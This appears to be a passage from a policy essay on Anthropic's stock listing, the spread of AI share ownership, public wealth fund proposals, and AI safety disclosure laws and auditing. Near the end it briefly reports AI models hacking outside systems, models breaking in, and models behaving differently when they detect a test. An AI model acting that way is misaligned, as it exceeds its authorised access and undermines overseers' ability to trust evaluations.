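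These estimates somewhat overstate how concentrated the ownership of listed shares is. They come from the Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts*, which include shares in private corporations, mostly owned by rich people, and count 401(k) accounts and other workplace pensions separately. The *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview* explains that figures for quarters after the latest survey are forecasts, so the 2026 numbers, published in June, still rested on the 2022 survey.

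The boom in share prices has mostly benefited people who were already rich. ABC News' *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds* (2026) reports that the median wealth of the richest tenth of families rose 31% between 2022 and 2025, to $3.6 million, while the youngest families became poorer. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026) found that most families' income and wealth had grown moderately, but more families were under financial stress. Families who are behind on their debts are unlikely to be buying shares.

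Share ownership is much rarer in many other countries. In Germany, the shareholders' institute Deutsches Aktieninstitut counted about 12 million people with shares or share funds in 2024, roughly one in six of those aged 14 and over. In India, a 2025 survey by the market regulator found that fewer than one household in ten invested in shares, funds or other securities. Australia is an exception because employers must by law pay into retirement funds that invest heavily in shares. AI may change people's work in all these countries, but most of them will own little or nothing of the companies that build it.

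### Where a trillion dollars would go

Suppose Anthropic's value rose by another $1 trillion. How much would reach the poorer half of US households? The answer depends on five assumptions.

1. Every share gains equally, including those Anthropic has promised but not yet issued. That makes about 18.3 billion shares.
2. The public float, meaning the shares outsiders can freely trade, consists of the 1.127 billion sold in the IPO, including the banks' extra shares.
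3. Anthropic's float has the same mix of owners as the whole US stock market. Ehsan's figures show US households owning 42.1% of that market directly and another 17.7% through pensions, insurers and similar vehicles. Foreign investors and various institutions hold the rest.
4. The poorer half of households owns 1.1% of the direct holdings and 5% of the pension holdings. The 5% is a guess, probably a generous one.
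5. Amazon's and Google's shares rise by the full gain on their Anthropic stakes, and those companies' owners follow the same pattern.

| | Through the IPO shares | Through Amazon and Google |
|---|---|---|
| Part of Anthropic's shares | 6.2% | 20.3% |
| Gain | $62 billion | $203 billion |
| US households' direct holdings | $26 billion | $85 billion |
| US households' pensions and insurance | $11 billion | $36 billion |
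| Poorer half of US households | $0.8 billion | $2.7 billion |
| Per household in the poorer half | $12 | $41 |

The poorer half of US households would get about $3.6 billion of the $1 trillion, or $53 per household before tax. An equal split among all US households would give each about $7,500. Doubling the guess about pensions from 5% to 10% would raise the poorer half's gain to only $88 per household.

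Most of this small gain would come through Amazon and Google, which were listed long before Anthropic. The IPO itself would add $12 per household.

Anthropic's float will grow as employees and early investors sell, but that wouldn't help the poorer half of households much. Even if the whole company had the same mix of owners as the rest of the market, those households would get only about $13.5 billion of the trillion, or $200 each. The main obstacle is that they own few shares of any company, which a listing can't change.

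### Buyers also take the losses

Early investors who sell after a listing keep their gains even if the price later falls, and the people who buy from them take on that risk. People who bought Anthropic shares at the offer price and sold in the dip a few days later lost money, although earlier backers had multiplied theirs. Buyers who waited longer to sell did better.

A general fall in AI shares would do much more damage than a fall in Anthropic alone. Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026) reports that shares made up a record 33% of US household wealth at the end of 2025, compared with about 27% when the internet boom peaked in early 2000. After that peak, the Nasdaq lost more than three-quarters of its value in two and a half years. Rich households have made most of the gains and would bear most of the loss in dollars. But people who own no shares, and so have gained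 little from the boom, could still lose their jobs in a crash if companies cut back.

### Would shareholders vote to protect AI companies?

If millions of people's savings depend on AI developers, politicians may hesitate to restrain those companies. Listing a developer would then make it less accountable to the state, even though it would have more owners.

In *Machiavellian Privatization* (2002), Bruno Biais and Enrico Perotti modelled a government that sells state companies' shares cheaply to middle-income voters to give them a stake in the companies' profits. Once those voters own enough, they have a reason to oppose any later government that would reduce those profits. The shares have to reach the voters who decide elections, so selling them mainly to the rich would not work.

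There is some evidence that owning shares changes how people vote. In *Stock Ownership and Political Behavior*, Markku Kaustia, Samuli Knüpfer and Sami Torstila (2016) studied customer-owned companies in Finland that went public, which gave shares to many customers who had never set out to invest. In the affected areas, a 10% increase in share ownership raised the vote for right-of-centre parties by roughly 1% to 3%.

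In an experiment in England, Yotam Margalit and Moses Shayo gave people money to invest over six weeks and varied what participants could invest in (*How Markets Shape Values and Political Preferences*, 2021). Those who invested in shares moved to the right on policy and on questions such as equality and personal responsibility, apparently because they came to know markets better and distrust them less. People who change in this way might well become less willing to regulate AI companies.

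An experiment in Israel suggests that owning shares can change how people vote even when they have little to gain financially. Before the 2015 election, Saumitra Jha and Moses Shayo gave randomly chosen voters Israeli or Palestinian shares, or money to invest in them, and encouraged them to trade for up to seven weeks. These voters became more likely than a comparison group to vote for parties that supported the peace process (*Valuing Peace*, 2019). The sums were too small for anyone to profit noticeably from the election result. Participants had instead become more aware of what conflict could cost the economy.

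Owning shares in AI companies could therefore make voters more worried about an AI-assisted attack on the banking system, which would hurt all their investments, but also more hostile to a tax on AI profits. None of these studies concerned AI, and participants in the two experiments traded actively. The effect on most savers is probably weaker, since someone with $75 of Anthropic inside a retirement fund may not know they own it.

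Wide ownership hasn't always protected a company. In 1998, the largest US tobacco companies agreed to pay 46 states at least $206 billion over 25 years, although pension funds and many ordinary savers owned their shares. But tobacco was a small part of most portfolios. A law that held back the whole AI industry could also hurt chipmakers and cloud companies, and Ehsan notes that Nvidia alone made up 7.58% of one of the largest US index funds in March.

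Governments also have a direct interest in the share price through taxes. California, where Anthropic has its headquarters, taxes income and investment gains at up to 13.3%. If employees sold a tenth of their shares, which NPR reported are worth $232 billion, the state could collect as much as $3 billion. That money would help pay for schools and healthcare for people who own no shares. It would also give California's legislators, who write some of the strictest AI laws in the United States, a reason to want Anthropic's share price to stay high.

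## How could everyone be given a share in AI companies?

A country that wanted everyone to own part of an AI developer, including people with no savings, would have to hand out the shares or the income from them. Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman have all suggested this. They disagree about how much the companies should give up, whether people should receive shares or only money, and who should cast the shareholder votes.

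### A yearly levy paid in shares

In the essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman (2021) proposed an American Equity Fund. Every large company would give the fund new shares worth 2.5% of its market value each year, and landowners would pay it 2.5% of their land's value in dollars.

Suppose a company starts with 1,000 shares and the fund keeps every share it receives. In the first year the company issues 25 new shares to the fund, so the fund owns 25 out of 1,025.

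| After | Shares in total | Fund's shares | Fund's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1,025 | 25 | 2.4% |
| 5 years | 1,131 | 131 | 11.6% |
| 10 years | 1,280 | 280 | 21.9% |
| 20 years | 1,639 | 639 | 39.0% |
| 29 years | 2,046 | 1,046 | 51.1% |

After *n* years the fund owns 1 − 1/1.025ⁿ of the company. That is 22% after ten years rather than 25%, because each new issue also dilutes the shares the fund already holds. The other owners are diluted too, so someone who began with 10% would have 7.8% after ten years, though perhaps of a much more valuable company.

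Under Altman's terms, the fund would distribute all its shares and cash each year among all citizens over 18, so citizens together would own 22% after ten years only if none of them sold. They could sell shares they had received but couldn't sell or borrow against future payments. Altman didn't specify who would vote the shares, but presumably each citizen would vote their own.

Altman estimated that each adult would receive about $13,500 a year after a decade. He assumed 250 million adults, companies worth $100 trillion and land worth $60 trillion, with the tax lowering both values by 15%. More than a third of the money would come from land, and most of the rest from companies that don't build AI. At its price in early December, Anthropic would contribute about 1.3 shares per adult, worth about $160. A levy on AI developers alone would therefore pay people far less than Altman estimated.

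Altman defended the plan in a seminar with the tax economist William Gale, transcribed in GovAI's *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022). He said a wealth tax on people would be too hard to administer, but a company has a share price and it is "easy to take some". Gale loved the idea of making everybody an owner but expected people to move money into things the levy didn't cover, such as gold and art. Altman worried more that companies would pay cash out to shareholders instead of investing it, which would reduce the market value used to calculate the levy. He also said his economic and policy predictions were "probably bad".

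### OpenAI's public wealth fund and the 5% gift

OpenAI's own proposal, published in April 2026, is vaguer. *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, by Gardels, quotes its plan for a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. The fund would hold long-term investments in AI companies and in businesses that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI left governments and AI companies to work out where the money would come from. The suggestion to use Altman's old levy comes from Gardels, not from OpenAI's proposal.

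Tech Policy Press called OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) a "policymercial", meaning marketing presented as policy. OpenAI describes the ideas in the paper as "intentionally early and exploratory", and it announced in *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* that it was funding 14 outside projects to test and challenge them.

Altman had meanwhile been privately pitching a more specific plan to Trump administration officials since early 2025, according to *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (Nolan, 2026). AI companies would donate shares to the federal government, and industry sources expected each company to give between 1% and 5%. Trump took up the idea in June, telling reporters that the public would benefit from AI's success and "they're gonna like it better" (Axios, *Trump: U.S. stake in AI giants "could be a beautiful thing"*, 2026). On 2 July,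 *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (The Irish Times, 2026) reported that OpenAI was in early talks about giving the government 5%.

At the $1.25 trillion valuation in OpenAI's latest fundraising, a 5% stake would be worth $62.5 billion, or about $183 for each person in the United States. If the government kept the shares and paid out 5% of their value annually, each person would get about $9 a year.

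The administration would probably need permission from Congress to hold the shares, Nolan reports. In February 2025, Trump ordered officials to plan a national wealth fund, but none existed sixteen months later, according to Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026). In October, *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) still described an AI wealth fund as an idea in circulation. Not every developer had signed up, either. Anthropic had suggested a sovereign wealth fund to share AI's gains, but a person close to the company said in June that it wasn't discussing a gift of shares with the administration.

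### Half of every large AI company

Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, wants to make the transfer compulsory and ten times as large. He introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) in the US Senate on 18 June as S. 4825. It would impose a one-time tax on AI companies, paid in new shares, that would give the government half of each company. A company with 1,000 shares would issue another 1,000, halving existing shareholders' stakes. Whenever the company later issued shares, including to staff, it would owe the fund a matching number.

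The tax would apply to any company with more than $200 million a year in AI sales. The Senate text defines AI broadly enough to include chips, data centres and advanced robots as well as large models. Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from their AI business. Alphabet would have to split its AI from its search advertising, and SpaceX its AI from its rockets. The bill also forbids any business outside AI to hold an AI company. It doesn't define "hold", but read literally, it would require Amazon, a retailer, to give up its shares in Anthropic.

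The fund would receive half of every share class, so founders could no longer use special shares to outvote everyone else. At Anthropic, one share gives the founders most of the general vote, and another lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect most of the board. The company would apparently have to issue a second copy of each, which would give the government half of both powers. Half the votes is just short of a majority, but the government could block any proposal and would usually win votes, because many small shareholders don't vote.

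A seven-member commission would cast the votes. The president would nominate its members from lists drawn up by the leaders of the House and Senate, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. Members couldn't own shares in AI companies, and they couldn't work for one for five years after leaving the commission. The commission would name as many directors as its votes allowed. Nobody could sue these directors for putting worker welfare or public safety ahead of profit, so they would have more freedom to do this than Anthropic's current directors have.

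Sanders's announcement, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimates that paying out 5% of the fund a year would give each person in America more than $1,000. That 5% is $350 billion, which is enough to pay each person $1,000 once a year, not every month as stated in the headline of Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026).

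The source of the cash is much less clear. The fund would own shares, and few AI companies pay dividends close to 5% of their value. Anthropic had an operating loss over the first nine months of 2026. Under the bill, no payment may require the fund to sell its shares. If the fund sold 5% of its shares every year to make the payments, its half of each company would shrink to about 30% in ten years. Congress would have to choose between making the promised payments and keeping the fund's votes, or find the $350 billion elsewhere.

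Sanders's office also says that if AI companies lost value, the companies would bear the losses, not the government. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, so it couldn't lose money on them. But people who had come to rely on the payments would receive less.

No other senator had cosponsored the bill by the day after its release, according to Beecher Local. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. The idea is more popular with the public. In a July survey, 69% supported making AI companies give half their stock to a public fund (Stanciuc, 2026, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*). Support for a proposal often falls once people hear the case against it, so the figure is better evidence of public interest than of how people would vote.

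### Accounts for children

The United States already has one programme that gives people shares. Trump Accounts, which opened on 4 July 2026, are investment accounts for children. The government puts $1,000 into the account of each citizen born from 2025 to 2028, and families and friends can add up to $5,000 a year. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 6 million children had signed up by early July and that 1.4 million of them qualified for the $1,000.

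The law requires the accounts to hold low-fee funds that track an index of mostly American companies. Such funds usually weight companies by the value of their freely traded shares. A child with $1,000 in a fund covering the whole US market would own roughly a dollar's worth of Anthropic stock, which the fund's manager would vote.

Rich families can add far more than the government does. At a 6% return, the government's $1,000 grows to about $2,850 in 18 years. If a family also adds $5,000 every year, the account reaches about $157,000. The economist Darrick Hamilton told Fortune (2025) that the accounts were "upside down" and would increase inequality. He had designed an earlier scheme, baby bonds, that would have given poor children the most.

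Donors could narrow the gap by giving to poorer children. Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, plans to give one SpaceX share each to more than 2 million children, mainly from lower-income families in Texas (Hoffman 2026, *SpaceX No. 2 exec donates $320 million of stock to Trump Accounts*). The shares were worth $165 apiece in July. Because of the index-fund rule, the accounts would presumably have to sell the shares or get an exemption.

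That rule protects children from depending on a single company. When *The New York Times* reported in May that officials had discussed letting billionaires donate shares in single companies, Fortune (2026) described readers' alarm that one child might get the next Nvidia and another the next Enron. The investor Brad Gerstner, who had championed the accounts, called the Times report misleading. A child who owned only SpaceX shares would have a real stake in one AI developer but could lose most of its value. An index fund reduces that risk by holding so many companies that the child's stake in any one developer is tiny.

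### Sharing profits without shares

A company can also share its gains without giving anyone stock. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposed that AI developers sign a binding promise to donate part of any extraordinarily large profits. Under its illustrative scale, a company would owe nothing on annual profits up to 0.1% of world economic output (now about $120 billion), 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% on profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. A developer that made $2 trillion in profit in a year would donate about $171 billion.

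Companies give up little by signing the promise while such profits look unlikely, which is why O'Keefe and colleagues wanted them to sign early. It is also one of the few proposals meant for people everywhere. Most of the others would pay only Americans, although AI will affect workers in every country. Altman conceded at the GovAI seminar that the world would eventually need a global solution.

The clause has two weaknesses. A company can often move profits or delay reporting them, but its share price is harder to manipulate. And a company making a tenth of the world's income might be powerful enough to ignore a contract. No frontier developer is publicly known to have signed such a clause. OpenAI's old cap on investors' profits had a similar purpose, but the company replaced it with ordinary shares in 2025.

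That restructuring left the OpenAI Foundation with about 26% of the company's shares and a right to more if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. The Foundation also appoints the company's directors. It initially committed $25 billion, mainly to health research and to making society more resilient to AI. Later fundraising has probably reduced its percentage of the shares. If it now holds 20%, its shares are worth about $250 billion, and spending 5% of that each year would provide $12.5 billion annually.

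Divided among everyone in the world, this would come to about $1.50 each, so the Foundation can do more good by paying for things like medical research. But that is charity, because the Foundation's directors choose the projects and nobody is entitled to a payment.

### What happened when governments tried it

Alaska has paid its residents from a public fund since 1982. The state puts part of its oil royalties into the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests them around the world, and almost every resident gets an equal payment each year. Residents can't sell their claim to future payments, to rich investors or anyone else. The payments have been unsteady, and the Senate text lists $3,284 for 2022, $1,312 for 2023, $1,702 for 2024 and $1,000 for 2025. Politics has affected them as much as markets have. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half to save money, and politicians have argued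 over its size ever since.

Norway's oil fund helps pay for public services and pays nothing directly to individuals. It was worth about $2.1 trillion at the end of 2025, or more than $350,000 per Norwegian. The fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares but may not hold more than 10% of the votes in any company. It publishes how it will vote before shareholders' meetings. The fund can invest only outside Norway, so the Norwegian state rarely regulates the companies the fund invests in.

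Cameron objects that AI companies are nothing like the industries behind these funds. One large difference is that Alaska and Norway collected cash from a resource the state controlled and invested it in thousands of companies, while Sanders's fund would start with shares in a single industry. If investors lost faith in AI, the fund's value could fall by more than half, as technology shares did after 2000. But this concentration has an advantage, because the fund would pay the most if AI companies grew rich by replacing workers, which is when those workers would most need the money.

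In the 1980s, Margaret Thatcher's government tried to turn ordinary Britons into long-term shareholders by selling state companies to the public at low prices. When it sold half of British Telecom in 1984, small buyers paid a first instalment of 50p a share, and the shares ended their first day at 93p. Many people sold immediately. British Airways had more than a million shareholders after its sale in 1987 and fewer than half as many about a year later.

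The number of shareholders in Britain still rose, from about 3 million in 1979 to roughly 11 million by the early 1990s. But most of them held shares in only one or two companies, and the proportion of the British stock market owned by individuals fell from 28% in 1981 to 20% in 1990, according to official statistics. Pension funds, insurers and foreign investors owned a growing part of the rest.

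Russia went further in 1992 by giving every citizen, including children, a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Prices were rising so fast that many people sold their vouchers, often for less than $20. Others put them into investment funds that later collapsed. Managers and well-connected investors bought up vouchers and shares cheaply, and within a few years a small number of men controlled much of Russian industry.

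These cases are relevant to Altman's plan because it would give people shares they could sell the next day. Gale expected people to hold on to shares more readily than cash. Britain's experience suggests that many wouldn't, and people short of money would have the best reason to sell. The cash may be what they need most, but richer buyers would end up with the future profits and the votes. A fund that keeps the shares and pays out money would prevent these sales, but somebody other than the public would cast the votes.

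### Does the developer have to be listed?

| Proposal | Who pays | Who receives | Who votes the shares | Is a listing needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's levy | Owners of large companies and land | Every adult US citizen | Not specified | No |
| OpenAI's public wealth fund | Not decided | Every citizen | Not specified | No |
| 5% gift | OpenAI's existing owners | The US government, perhaps households | Not decided | No |
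| Sanders's bill | Owners of large AI companies | Everyone in the US | A federal commission | No |
| Trump Accounts | Taxpayers, families and donors | Children | Index fund managers | Yes |
| Windfall clause | The company that signs it | Potentially everyone | Nobody, as no shares change hands | No |
| OpenAI Foundation | It already owns its shares | Charitable projects | The Foundation | No |

A public listing makes most of these schemes easier to run. A levy of 2.5% of a company's value requires an agreed valuation, and a stock exchange provides a price every trading day. OpenAI has no such price. When it cut its target valuation by about $150 billion this autumn, the implied value of a 5% stake fell by about $7.5 billion. A fund can also sell listed shares quickly when it needs cash, whereas a private company can often stop shareholders from selling.

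A listing still isn't essential. Under Sanders's bill, officials would value unlisted shares at least once a year, using the latest private sale or an appraisal. Altman would let private companies with more than $1 billion in revenue put off the levy until they listed, or pay in cash if they stayed private for too long. A company that put it off for five years would owe the fund 11.6% of its shares all at once.

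The government must include private companies in any levy, or it would give them a strong reason never to list. The most valuable companies already feel little need to go public, according to an opinion piece in Fortune (2026). A levy on listed companies alone would apply to Anthropic but not OpenAI.

### The state as owner and regulator

A government that owned part of a developer could demand answers as a shareholder as well as through the law. How much power this added would depend on whether its shares carried votes.

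The directors of Sanders's commission could ask for internal test results that outsiders now see only if the developer lets them, and they could vote to stop a release. The commission would publish its votes every quarter. In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue that critics of government stakes overlook such "civic dividends". The arrangement would meet Bovens's definition of accountability, because someone acting for the public could question managers and remove them.

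But the commission would struggle to slow the whole industry down. The bill forbids it to use its votes in competing companies in any way that coordinates their competitive conduct. It could make Anthropic or OpenAI wait in separate decisions, but making both wait together would invite a lawsuit. Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down, but this clause would leave an industry-wide slowdown to ordinary regulation.

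Giving the government voting shares in a developer could also make it harder for the developer to refuse the government's demands. If a federal commission had held half of Anthropic's votes and several board seats in February 2026, the government might have used them to settle the Pentagon's dispute with the company. The bill lets the president remove commissioners only for misconduct or neglect, but the Supreme Court has been narrowing such protections.

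Ownership could also make the government a more lenient regulator. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, warns that the state would have a reason never to let these companies fail. The bill bars the fund from rescuing a failing AI company, but Congress could still rescue one with other money. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, raises the same conflict of interest over the much smaller stake OpenAI discussed.

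The size of the conflict depends on how widely a rule applies. If a safety order reduced Anthropic's value by 10%, Sanders's fund would lose about $79 billion and the yearly payment would fall by about $12 a person, which few voters would notice. If a law reduced the value of all AI companies by 10%, the payment would fall by about $100 a person, and many voters would complain to their legislators. The state would therefore find it harder to restrain the whole industry than a single company, although the most serious risks from AI probably call for rules that cover every developer.

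A stake without votes creates less of a conflict, partly because the government's 21% tax on corporate profits already works much like owning a fifth of every profitable company without a vote. Another 5% of OpenAI would hardly change the government's incentives or make OpenAI more accountable. Reuters' *Three ways Trump could get a stake in AI firms* (2026) lists exchanging federal funding for shares as one route to a stake. The government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel that way in August 2025, accepting no board seat and agreeing to vote with Intel's directors on most matters.

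The developer may gain more from such an arrangement than the public does. Zuckerman (2026) suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that AI companies may want the state as a part-owner to insure themselves against regulation. Nolan similarly argues that a small gift before an IPO would cost OpenAI relatively little and earn it significant goodwill. The public would receive only $9 a person a year in return.

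Norway's rule against investing at home avoids most of the problem, but the United States can't copy it, because most of the leading developers are American. Other countries can, and a listing gives them a way to invest. The Norwegian and Kenyan governments, for example, can't tax Anthropic in shares and are unlikely to be invited into a private funding round, but since November they have been able to buy its shares on the Nasdaq. If they did, their citizens would receive some of the profits but have no more say over Claude than any other Class A shareholder. Norway has also found that even a small owner can become reluctant to give up the returns. In November 2025, its parliament suspended the fund's rules on excluding companies for ethical reasons, partly because the finance minister feared that they would force it to sell Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet.

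## Could the same accountability be had without a listing?

Lawmakers can order a developer to publish its accounts or its safety tests even if it isn't listed and the government owns no part of it. A private company can also let outsiders inspect its models. Some of these duties already apply to OpenAI.

### Private companies with many shareholders

US law requires some companies whose shares don't trade on an exchange to report much as listed companies do. Under section 12(g) of the Securities Exchange Act, a company with more than $10 million in assets must register with the SEC once 2,000 people hold a class of its shares, or once 500 people who are not accredited investors do. The company counts its holders at the end of its financial year and then has 120 days to register. After that, it files the same regular reports as a listed company, including audited annual accounts. It must also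 follow the SEC's rules on shareholder votes and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's protections for employees who report fraud.

Congress set these numbers in 2012. Before that, the limit was 500 holders of any kind, low enough to push companies to go public. Google's founders told investors in 2004 that the rule's deadline had hastened their decision to list. Facebook expected to cross the limit in 2011 and listed the following year.

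Companies can now stay under the rule's limit on holders much more easily. Employees who receive shares as pay don't count, and a fund normally counts as one holder however many people have invested in it. Suppose a developer gives shares to 5,000 employees and sells more to 300 funds, each with 1,000 investors. About 305,000 people then have money at stake, but the developer has only 300 holders under the rule. SpaceX didn't publish its accounts until it was preparing to list, when it was already one of the world's most valuable companies and thousands of its employees held shares.

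Altman expects OpenAI to cross these limits at some point, as Rogelberg reported, but the company could probably delay that for years by choosing its investors carefully.

Allison Herren Lee, then an SEC commissioner, suggested in a 2021 speech that the agency reconsider how it counts the people behind each fund, but the SEC never changed the rule. Congress could also base the reporting requirement on a company's size instead of its number of shareholders. In Britain, nearly every limited company has to file annual accounts that anyone can read, and large ones generally need an audit. Google DeepMind's main British company files them. A similar US rule would have made OpenAI explain how it counts revenue before newspapers reported a figure $20 billion too high.

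Publishing accounts would add less accountability at a private company than at a listed one, because short sellers and most analysts would have little reason to study them. OpenAI could also object that rivals would learn its costs, though Anthropic has already had to accept rivals learning its own.

### Safety laws that cover everyone

Financial accounts show little about how a model behaves. Three recent laws address this directly, and all three apply whether or not the developer is listed.

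California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and requires the most of those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and they must follow it. With each new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessment and say how much outsiders were involved. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

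Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that, under the law, the state trusts companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence because they have most of the expertise, and government bodies then check what they say. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also argues that required transparency is the right place to start, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The weakness is that each developer writes the framework the state will judge it by, so it can make its promises harder to break by keeping them vague.

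Unlike securities law, SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk whether or not investors care. If a private developer lied about a safety test and its valuation didn't move, California could still take it to court.

However, SB 53 didn't cover the hack by OpenAI's models this summer, which state senator Scott Wiener calls a mistake, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The duty to report applies mainly when somebody dies or is injured, or when a catastrophe occurs, and the hack injured nobody. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen it, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. A listing would not have closed this gap, because the SEC's four-day notice for cyberattacks covers attacks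 on a company's own systems, but not attacks by its models on someone else.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and large developers must register with the state by then. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that the act uses the same computing and revenue thresholds as California and also requires a published safety framework and a report on each model. Developers have only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so the state may keep them from the public. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also says that a similar law starts in Illinois in 2027.

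The European Union's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Every developer must publish a summary of the material it used for training. Those with the most capable models must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. Most safety documents go to the AI Office, so the public sees summaries at most.

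| Law | Main audience | What triggers disclosure | Who checks | Heaviest sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US securities law | Investors | Selling shares to the public or having too many holders, then fixed dates and certain events | Auditors for the accounts, and SEC staff | Damages for investors' losses, fines, and prison for deliberate fraud |
| SB 53 | The public and California officials | A new model, a change to the framework or a serious incident | State officials, with no routine audit | $1 million per violation |
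| RAISE Act | The public and New York officials | Much the same, plus registration | A new state office and the attorney general | $3 million for a repeat violation |
| EU AI Act | The AI Office | Selling or offering a model in the EU, or a serious incident | The AI Office, which can test models itself | 3% of worldwide revenue, or an order to withdraw the model |

The two state fines are tiny for companies of this size. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes. The European fine is more serious. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was over $33 billion, so a fine of 3% of the full year's revenue would be at least $1 billion.

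A false prospectus could cost much more. Under section 11 of the Securities Act, people who bought shares in an offering can recover their losses if the prospectus contained a material falsehood, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. If a falsehood about safety came to light and Anthropic's shares fell from the offer price of $83 to $60, holders of the 1.127 billion shares sold in the IPO would lose about $26 billion. They would recover less if Anthropic showed that something else caused part of the fall, and buyers who couldn't trace their shares to the offering couldn't use this section. A developer that has only sold shares privately doesn't face this kind of claim. Its investors can sue for fraud, but they generally have to show that it misled them knowingly or recklessly.

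None of the three AI laws gives people harmed by a model much of a role in enforcement, but another new California law, SB 1119, shows that lawmakers can provide one. According to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), it requires operators of companion chatbots used by minors to have independent child safety audits. A child who suffers actual harm from a violation can sue, or a parent can sue on the child's behalf. Securities law gives investors an audit and a right to sue. SB 1119 gives something similar to people affected by the product, without requiring them to own shares or the company to be listed.

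### Auditing a model

The federal government has preferred voluntary promises. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an accord that Donald Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026. Under the accord, each company should have four layers of control: internal controls on its models, an internal team to check that those controls work, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee all of this. Listed companies already control their accounting in much the same way, and the accord extends the approach to safety and to OpenAI, the only signatory that isn't listed.

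Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the six labs have now agreed to hire their external auditors by 31 December and aim for a first committee review by 31 January. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty.

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks Anthropic needs such outside checks more than it needs better rules. A company that governs itself has to choose its principles, apply them to real decisions, and find and report its own failures. In *Berkeley Law professor*, Gadinis (2026) considers Anthropic a leader at writing rules. In 2023, Anthropic published the first policy tying safety tests to a model's capabilities, and two rivals adopted similar ones within months. He also thinks it has applied its rules openly, for example when it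 held back Mythos in the spring.

Gadinis finds Anthropic exposed on monitoring. The company warns in its prospectus, for example, that its models have behaved differently when they detected a test, and that its monitoring doesn't cover every deployment. People who discover a failure inside their own company are also tempted to hide it. Gadinis lists Equity Funding in 1973, Enron in 2001, Lehman Brothers in 2008 and FTX in 2022 as companies where insiders knew of the problems long before outsiders did.

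Anthropic can answer that it has disclosed embarrassing failures, including break-ins by its own models. That counts in its favour, but outsiders know only about the failures it has found and chosen to report, so they can't tell how many others there are. Gadinis's examples support a stronger conclusion than he draws. Three of the four companies were listed and all four had auditors, so neither a listing nor an auditor is enough to ensure accountability. Much depends on the terms on which the auditor works.

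| | Financial auditor of a listed US company | Anthropic's outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Access | All the records it needs, or it can refuse to approve the accounts | Comparable to an employee's, by agreement |
| Independence | No shares in the client and hardly any consulting for it | No shares, but Anthropic pays at least one of them |
| Publication | The company must publish the auditor's opinion | Depends on the agreement with each evaluator |

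An evaluator that sees only the finished model can test its behavior but can't tell whether the company ignored a warning during training. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Accenture evaluators would work inside the company, observe models during development, follow decisions about them and talk to staff. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that a team from METR had also started to receive employee-like access. This is more access than most laws require, but Anthropic can presumably end it when an agreement expires.

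Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it. Accenture fits this poorly, because Anthropic pays for its work, though Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). The two companies had also formed a joint business group in December 2025 to bring Claude to large companies. The SEC would generally not let an accounting firm audit a company with which it had that kind of partnership. Other business with a client gives an auditor more to lose by upsetting it. In 2000, for example, Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services.

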